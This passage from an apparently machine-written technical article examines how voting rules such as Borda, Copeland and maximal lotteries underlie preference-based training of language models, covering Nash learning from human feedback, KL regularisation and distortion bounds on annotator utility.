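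Borda and Copeland both turn the votes into a ranking, and training then shifts the model towards the top of it. A developer can instead choose the distribution of outputs directly from the pairwise vote shares. The best-known method is a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if annotators prefer a response drawn from p to one drawn from any other distribution q at least half the time on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists, and some papers call it the von Neumann winner.

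If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it every time. Any distribution that sometimes gave another response would lose on average to one that always gave the Condorcet winner. In the colour example, the maximal lottery therefore chooses blue 100% of the time.

In a cycle of three responses, the lottery picks each one with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier cycle, 65% preferred a to b, 80% preferred b to c and 55% preferred c to a. The margins are 30, 60 and 10 percentage points, so the lottery picks response a 60% of the time, b 10% and c 30%. The lottery's expected margin against any single response is zero. Against a, for example, it has a 10% chance of picking b, which loses by 30 points, and a 30% chance of picking c, which wins by 10, so the two cancel out.

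*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions. Population consistency, which resembles reinforcement, requires that if two groups of people separately arrive at the same lottery, combining them does not change it. Composition consistency requires that the rule can first divide the probability between groups of similar responses and then divide each group's share among its members, so copies of a response do not affect the probabilities of the others. Maximal lotteries can combine Borda's reinforcement with Copeland's Condorcet consistency because their result can be a distribution.

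One weakness of maximal lotteries, listed by Kim and colleagues, is that they violate monotonicity, which Borda and Copeland both satisfy. Suppose that in the cycle above, 5% of annotators had ranked the responses a, c, b instead of a, b, c. Only 75% of annotators would then have preferred b to c, and the lottery would have chosen b 11% of the time. When those 5% move b above c, b's probability falls to 10%.

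Exact copies of a response do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, no matter how similar they are. Maximal lotteries also do nothing for a minority when there is a Condorcet winner. The two annotators who prefer red never get it, and the same is true under Copeland with a weak KL penalty.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses to write out the table of vote shares and solve for the lottery. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a training method for this problem called Nash learning from human feedback. Its preference model takes two responses and predicts the share of annotators who prefer the first. Because this model does not give each response a single score, it can represent cycles. Training then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a distribution of responses that no other distribution can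 beat on average.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, provided that annotators who are indifferent choose at random. In their experiments they used a version called self-play preference optimisation, which repeats three steps:

1. The language model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. Each response gets a reward equal to its average predicted vote share against the others.
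3. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

The reward in the second step is a Borda score, but the opponents come from the model's current outputs instead of a fixed dataset. In the colour example, red's score exceeds blue's only when green makes up more than a fifth of the opponents. If the model starts by giving each colour equally often, red has the highest score at first. But green loses heavily, so its share soon falls below a fifth. Blue then has the highest score and eventually dominates the model's outputs. Standard RLHF never switches from red to blue, because its reward model still reflects the original comparisons with green.

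When preferences form a cycle, making one response more common increases the reward of whichever response beats it, so the model's most likely response keeps changing. The algorithm therefore returns an average of the models from all rounds.

### What trained models have done

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They simulated 2,048 comparisons for each set of preferences and asked the model for its favourite colour. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with self-play.

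| Simulated preferences | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five annotators, three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same annotators, red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla | Always one colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows confirm that adding green changes the output of standard RLHF from blue to red in a real language model. In the third row, all three colours have the same Borda score, so small random differences in sampling and training probably determined RLHF's output.

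The conditions were unusually favourable to the theory. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero for both methods, so the experiment tested which response comes out on top, not the probabilities the formula predicts at a finite scale. The self-play model also got its vote shares directly from the simulated data instead of a learned preference model. Its training encouraged it to vary its answers, and 10% of each batch was a uniform sample of the colours, which could have helped it reach an even split in the cycle. A cycle with unequal margins, like the one with a 60–10–30 lottery, would be a harder test.

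Kim and colleagues measured how far trained models neglect minorities. For each option, they divided the model's probability of choosing it by the share of annotators who rank it first, and recorded the lowest ratio. A value of 1 means the outputs match the annotators' first choices, and 0 means some group's favourite never appears. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0. RLHF's choices won about 78% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, and Nash learning's won about 77%.

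Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model from Alibaba, on the simulated colour preferences of 1,000 people. The model trained with direct preference optimisation won 86% of comparisons with the original model, but its lowest ratio was 0.0000. Their own method gives each response a probability proportional to its smallest vote share in any contest. For the five annotators in the colour example, this would produce 60% blue and 40% red. The Qwen model trained with this method had a higher lowest ratio, 0.088, but won only 62% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group's favourite a share of the outputs.

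The difference was much smaller on a more realistic set of prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated groups with different preferences about expertise. Direct preference optimisation won 77.0% of comparisons with a lowest ratio of 0.132, and the proportional method won 76.1% with a lowest ratio of 0.143. These measurements were noisy because another language model had to classify the responses. Neither research group trained a language model on majority labels, so the Copeland outputs above are calculated rather than measured.

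### What the KL penalty changes

Most practical training includes a KL penalty, which changes the properties of each rule. For Nash learning, the regularised result satisfies a formula that Vojnović sets beside the one for RLHF. With β as the scale, it is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\Big(\beta \sum_b \pi(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b)\Big)$$

The average vote share against the model's own outputs replaces the fixed reward, so π appears on both sides of the equation. Solving it for the colours, with a reference model that gives each colour equal probability, produces the following outputs.

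| Scale β | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| 20 | 15% | 83% | 3% |

Blue becomes the most frequent answer only when the scale β exceeds about 2.3. Below that, the penalty keeps green common enough for red to stay ahead. These scales are not directly comparable with those for RLHF, because vote shares lie between 0 and 1 while Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit. But under standard RLHF with an even reference model, no scale puts blue ahead, because red has the higher reward.

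This difference fits the main result of *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026). The paper proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while Borda fails key conditions even with regularisation. It presents this as a reason to prefer practical algorithms based on the von Neumann winner over the standard RLHF objective.

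With two responses and no penalty, a change from 49.9% to 50.1% support moves a response from never appearing to always appearing. Regularised Nash learning instead multiplies the response's reference odds by e raised to the power β times its lead over 50%, so a small change in the votes causes only a small change in the outputs. This also limits what a few dishonest annotators can achieve. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) credits Korkmaz with proving that the KL-regularised equilibrium is approximately strategy-proof. The same work establishes population consistency, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a modified Pareto condition. These guarantees do not hold for every alternative to KL divergence.

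The improvements do not include strict Condorcet consistency, because at any finite scale every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The Condorcet winner may not even be the most common answer, as the table shows. The version of independence of irrelevant alternatives that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use for maximal lotteries requires the collective comparison of two output distributions to depend only on preferences about the responses in them. A third response can still change which of two others appears more often. At scale 1 with only red and blue available, regularised Nash learning gives blue 52% of the time, but when green is added, red becomes slightly more common than blue.

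## Which rule serves the annotators' interests better?

Which rule serves the annotators better depends on how strongly they feel, but a comparison shows only which response someone prefers. In the colour example, either rule could serve them better. Suppose each annotator's utility for a colour ranges from 0 to 1. The two who like red best value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. The three who like blue best value blue at 1 and green at 0, but their utility for red could be high or low.

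| Blue supporters' utility for red | Total for red | Total for blue | Total for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2×1 + 3×0.9 = 4.7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2×1 + 3×0.1 = 2.3 | 3 | 1 |

Both rows have the same ballots, so Borda picks red and Copeland picks blue in each. Borda's choice is better in the first row, and Copeland's is better in the second. Red and blue have equal totals when the blue supporters value red at one third. Adding utilities also assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, which cannot be checked from comparisons.

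### How much utility can a rule lose?

Since no rule can always find the best response from votes, theorists ask how bad its choice can be. The distortion of a rule is

$$\max_{\text{utilities}} \; \frac{\text{average utility of the best response}}{\text{average utility of the response the rule picks}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best response, and a distortion of 2 means it can get as little as half the achievable utility.

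If annotators never make mistakes, both rules have unbounded distortion. Suppose 51% of annotators value response a at 0.001 and b at 0, while the other 49% value b at 1 and a at 0. Both rules pick a, although b's average utility is about 960 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the value the majority places on a approaches 0.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite bounds by assuming annotators choose with some randomness. An annotator with utilities u(a) and u(b) picks a with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where η measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At η = 4.6, someone who values a at 1 and b at 0 still picks b 1% of the time. People with weak preferences choose almost at random, so vote shares now carry some information about how strong preferences are. In the example above, b would win with about 74% of the votes.

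The remaining loss comes from the curve of the logistic function. Near an even split, each unit of utility raises the chance of a vote at a rate of η/4. But a gap of one full unit, the largest possible, raises it by only σ(η) − ½, which is always less than one half. Strong preferences therefore earn fewer votes per unit of utility than weak ones. Writing U for average utility, Gölz and colleagues turn this into a bound for every pair:

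$$P(x \text{ over } y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\leq\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(x) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,U(y)$$

If x gets at least half the votes against y, the left side is not negative, so

$$\frac{U(y)}{U(x)} \leq C(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Nash learning looks for a distribution of outputs that no other distribution beats on average, so it also gets at least half the votes against the best response. Averaging the same inequality over its outputs shows that its distortion is at most C(η), which is about η/2 when choices are sharp (large η) and 2.34 at η = 4.6.

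No rule can guarantee a better result from one comparison per annotator, even with unlimited annotators. Suppose η = 5 and there are many responses. About 20% of annotators value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every contest is almost tied, and a small adjustment to the group sizes makes the ties exact. No rule can then identify the special response, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others, close to C(5), which is 2.53. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when each annotator gives several comparisons, provided that the rule gives any response that loses every contest at most a 1/m chance of winning.

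### Bounds for Borda and Copeland

Gölz and colleagues apply their inequality twice to bound Borda's distortion by C(η)², or roughly η²/4 for sharp choices. They also show that Borda's distortion can be nearly η. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, close most of this gap by proving that neither rule's distortion exceeds 2C(η). They also prove that Copeland's distortion, like Borda's, can be nearly η.

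| Sharpness η | Nash learning, C(η) | Older Borda bound, C(η)² | Newer bound for both rules, 2C(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound is an improvement only when η is above about 3.8. For noisier choices, the older one is tighter.

The Copeland winner either beats or ties the best response, or beats or ties a third response that beats or ties the best one, because otherwise the best response would have a higher Copeland score. Each of these steps can lose a factor of up to C(η), so C(η)² is a bound for Copeland too. Alipour and Goyal use a more careful argument to get a bound of 2C(η).

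A Condorcet winner needs only one step, because it either is the best response or beats it directly. So whenever a Condorcet winner exists, Copeland has the same guarantee as Nash learning. An example with η = 10 shows that Borda lacks this guarantee.

| Group | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 15% | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
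| Third | 69% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.262 | 0.042 | 0.160 |

Response a beats b with 57.0% of the votes and c with 50.3%, so Copeland picks a. If the data contain ten versions of c that annotators value equally, b gets 52.3% against each version, slightly more than a does. Borda then picks b by 5.66 to 5.60, even though b's average utility is less than a sixth of a's.

Copeland can make an equally bad choice when majority preferences form a cycle. If there is again only one version of c, and one percentage point of annotators moves from the second group to the third, c beats a with 50.2%, while a still beats b and b still beats c. Each response then has one Copeland point, so a tie-break could choose b, which has an average utility of 0.042, compared with 0.252 for a. Borda picks a because a's win over b is the largest of the three. The maximal lottery picks a 26% of the time, b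 3% and c 72%, which gives an average utility of 0.18.

Alipour and Goyal conclude that neither rule dominates the other. They also prove that, for large η, any rule that always picks one response using only majority directions, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5η/8. A training procedure that must settle on one response therefore cannot match Nash learning's guarantee of about η/2 using only majority labels.

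Giving every group's favourite a proportional share of the outputs can lower annotators' average utility much more. The first-choice target that Xiao and colleagues propose is equivalent to picking an annotator at random and using that person's favourite. Alipour and Goyal show that this rule's distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses. Suppose there are ten equal groups, each of which values its own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0. If annotators reliably choose the response they value more, a randomly chosen favourite has an average utility of 0.1, while Borda and Copeland both pick the compromise, which has an average utility of 0.9.

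All these bounds depend on where the utility scale starts. Annotators respond to differences in utility, but distortion is a ratio of utilities. Alipour and Goyal regard this mismatch as a weakness of the model. If everyone's utilities in the η = 10 example were higher by 1, the votes would be the same, but choosing b over a would reduce welfare by a factor of 1.2 instead of 6.2.

### Is RLHF worse than Borda?

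RLHF with a KL constraint, which sets a fixed limit on KL divergence in place of the penalty, can do much worse than Borda does without a constraint. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a large majority values response c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Almost all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, which usually wins. But the minority can make b beat c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a.

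This does harm because the reference model almost never produces c, and the constraint prevents training from making c common. RLHF therefore moves towards b, although a's average utility is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with η. If developers choose the two responses in each pair together rather than independently, the loss has no upper bound for any fixed η. Nash learning keeps its bound of C(η) in both cases because it compares the model with other models that satisfy the constraint, including the best one.

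*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the reference model produces. The paper analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps extreme values. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the reference model. A ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a B of only about 6.9.

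If the developer collects comparisons on the reference model's own outputs, the two distributions match and the distortion is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. This conclusion is much more favourable than that of Gölz and colleagues, but the examples are consistent, because old comparison data, or data from a different model, can still create the mismatch that caused the exponential loss.

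Neither analysis covers a model trained on majority labels with a KL constraint. Alipour and Goyal's bound for Copeland applies only to a rule that can choose any response.

### Why Copeland looks better when preferences are distances

Another branch of the theory represents annotators and responses as points in a space, and measures how poorly a response serves an annotator by the distance between them. Distortion is then the total distance from the annotators to the chosen response, divided by the lowest possible total. For annotators who always rank nearer responses higher, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, give the known values as 5 for Copeland and 2m − 1 for Borda with m responses. They credit both values to Anshelevich and colleagues, who also proved that no rule that always picks a single response can have distortion below 3.

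An earlier example shows where Borda's value comes from. Response c got 88% of the votes against each of eight other responses, but lost to x under Borda because everyone ranked x above the remaining seven. Suppose the 88% are located at c, x and the other seven responses are almost together at a distance of 1 from c, and the remaining 12% of annotators are halfway between c and x. The annotators' average distance is then 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 from c and 0.88 + 0.06 = 0.94 from x, a ratio of 15.7. As c's share rises to the threshold of 1 − 1/m, the ratio rises to 2m − 1, or 17 for nine responses. Copeland picks c throughout this range.

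Majorities are more informative here because distances link one person's strength of feeling to another's. Someone who prefers x to c can lose at most the distance between x and c when c wins. Everyone who prefers c is at least half that distance from x, so the choice matters to them too. In the model with general utilities, a majority may hardly care while a minority cares a great deal, so winning more contests is much weaker evidence of higher total utility.

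Goyal and Sarmasarkar also let annotators choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the ratio of two distances:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \big(d(a)/d(b)\big)^{\theta}}$$

At θ = 2, Copeland's distortion is at most about 2. Borda's distortion stays bounded for θ between 1 and 2, but for larger θ it grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ), where m is the number of responses. At θ = 4, for example, it grows with the square root of m. Enough noise therefore removes Borda's disadvantage in this model, at least in how distortion grows with m.

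Distances may reasonably model disagreement about how long or formal an answer should be. They fit the college-admissions chatbot less well, because the grant matters far more to some students than to others.

### When votes reveal average utility

If an annotator's chance of choosing a over b rose linearly with the difference in utility, a's vote share against b would be one half plus a constant times U(a) − U(b), and both rules would rank responses by average utility. The logistic function becomes almost linear as η shrinks, which is why C(η) approaches 1. Noisy choices are therefore better for ranking by average utility, if the developer can collect enough labels to estimate the vote shares.

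Siththaranjan and colleagues give another condition under which Borda recovers the ranking by average utility. Individual deviations from a response's average utility must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The vote share between two responses then depends only on the difference between their averages, so Copeland gives the same ranking. The researchers' simulation with numbers between 0 and 1 violated this condition because opinions differed only about numbers above 0.8. Independence would fail if someone who disliked one answer about the grant tended to dislike them all.

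*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) allows such correlations but assumes that departures from the average are symmetric, so for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the paper proves that the majority prefers whichever response has the higher average utility.

Their proof needs symmetry in the difference between two responses, which does not follow from symmetry in each response. Suppose three equal groups differ from the average by −1, 0 and 1 for response a, and by 0, 1 and −1 for response b. Both sets of deviations are symmetric, but if the two averages are equal, two groups prefer b by one unit and the third prefers a by two, so b wins the vote without having a higher average. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry in each annotator's whole set of feature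 weights, which rules out this case.

Their method replaces the logistic loss with one that approximates, as closely as possible, the number of votes the rewards contradict. If every response can have its own score, this number is what Kemeny's rule minimizes. Under the symmetry condition and without ties, the majority always prefers the response with higher average utility, so there are no cycles, and Kemeny's rule and Copeland give the same ranking.

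Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4o mini estimate how 200 personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, would choose between the answers in each pair. They fitted a linear utility function to each persona and drew simulated votes from these functions. The target was the average of the 200 functions' weights.

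| Measure | Standard reward model | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between learned and average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from average utility | 12–13% | about 8% |

The personas did not satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method can help even when its guarantee does not apply. An alternative that sorted users into two groups also improved on the standard model, but by less, and using three or five groups made it worse. These results are for Kemeny's objective, not for Copeland labels. The simulation drew its votes from linear utilities with logistic noise, so it cannot show whether real annotators' choices reveal their average utility equally well.

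A result by Aouad and colleagues partly explains the standard model's errors. They prove that when feature differences are normally distributed, the model learns an average of the annotators' weights in which people who choose more predictably count for less. They conclude that, in the limit, the model ignores the people who care most strongly. But under their own assumption, the discount factor is roughly inversely proportional to how strongly an annotator feels, so the annotator's total influence levels off instead of disappearing.

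According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), if each data source in turn is given slightly more weight at the RLHF solution, the changes in total utility average to zero. At the weighting that maximises total utility, each change would be zero. A developer could therefore increase total utility by reweighting the sources, but would need to know people's utilities to do so.

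The symmetry condition fails when a minority has much stronger preferences, as in the grant example. Aouad and colleagues describe a similar case, in which 70% of people gain one unit from an option and 30% lose, say, ten units. The option still gets 51% of the votes under logistic noise. They present this as a failure of standard RLHF, but Borda, Copeland and the sign estimator all make the same choice when there are only two options.

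Asking each person more than one question can provide the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how many people hold each set of preferences. A developer could then maximise total utility, or choose an objective that protects people who would otherwise do badly. Some other methods ask annotators to pick the best of three responses. Others record how long annotators take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

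### Giving different groups different answers

In the colour example, a model that can tell which annotator it is talking to can give the two red supporters red and the three blue supporters blue. This produces a total utility of 5 whether the blue supporters value red at 0.9 or 0.1, which is more than any single colour produces in either case.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method for services that know something about their users, such as their settings or custom instructions. The developer lists the groups in advance, and each user can belong to several. K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, each with little data, so training separate models is harder than it would be if the groups did not overlap. The method instead combines the response distributions it maintains for all of a user's groups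 and updates them from that user's single comparison.

With enough data, every group gets the same C(η) guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed distribution of responses for that group's members. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If that share is 1%, the guarantee requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as it would at 10%.

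The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members want similar things. Let s be the average utility that members lose when they get their group's best fixed distribution instead of their individual favourites. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the method falls short of that group's benchmark by at most (C(η) − 1)s, apart from sampling error. At η = 4.6, if s is 0.02, the shortfall is at most about 0.027. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite that the KL constraint allows, the distortion approaches 1.

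The test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings for evaluation. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than judging open-ended text, and the benefit depends on having groups that predict preferences. If a user's settings don't help predict what they want, the worst-case bound is no better than with a single distribution for everyone.
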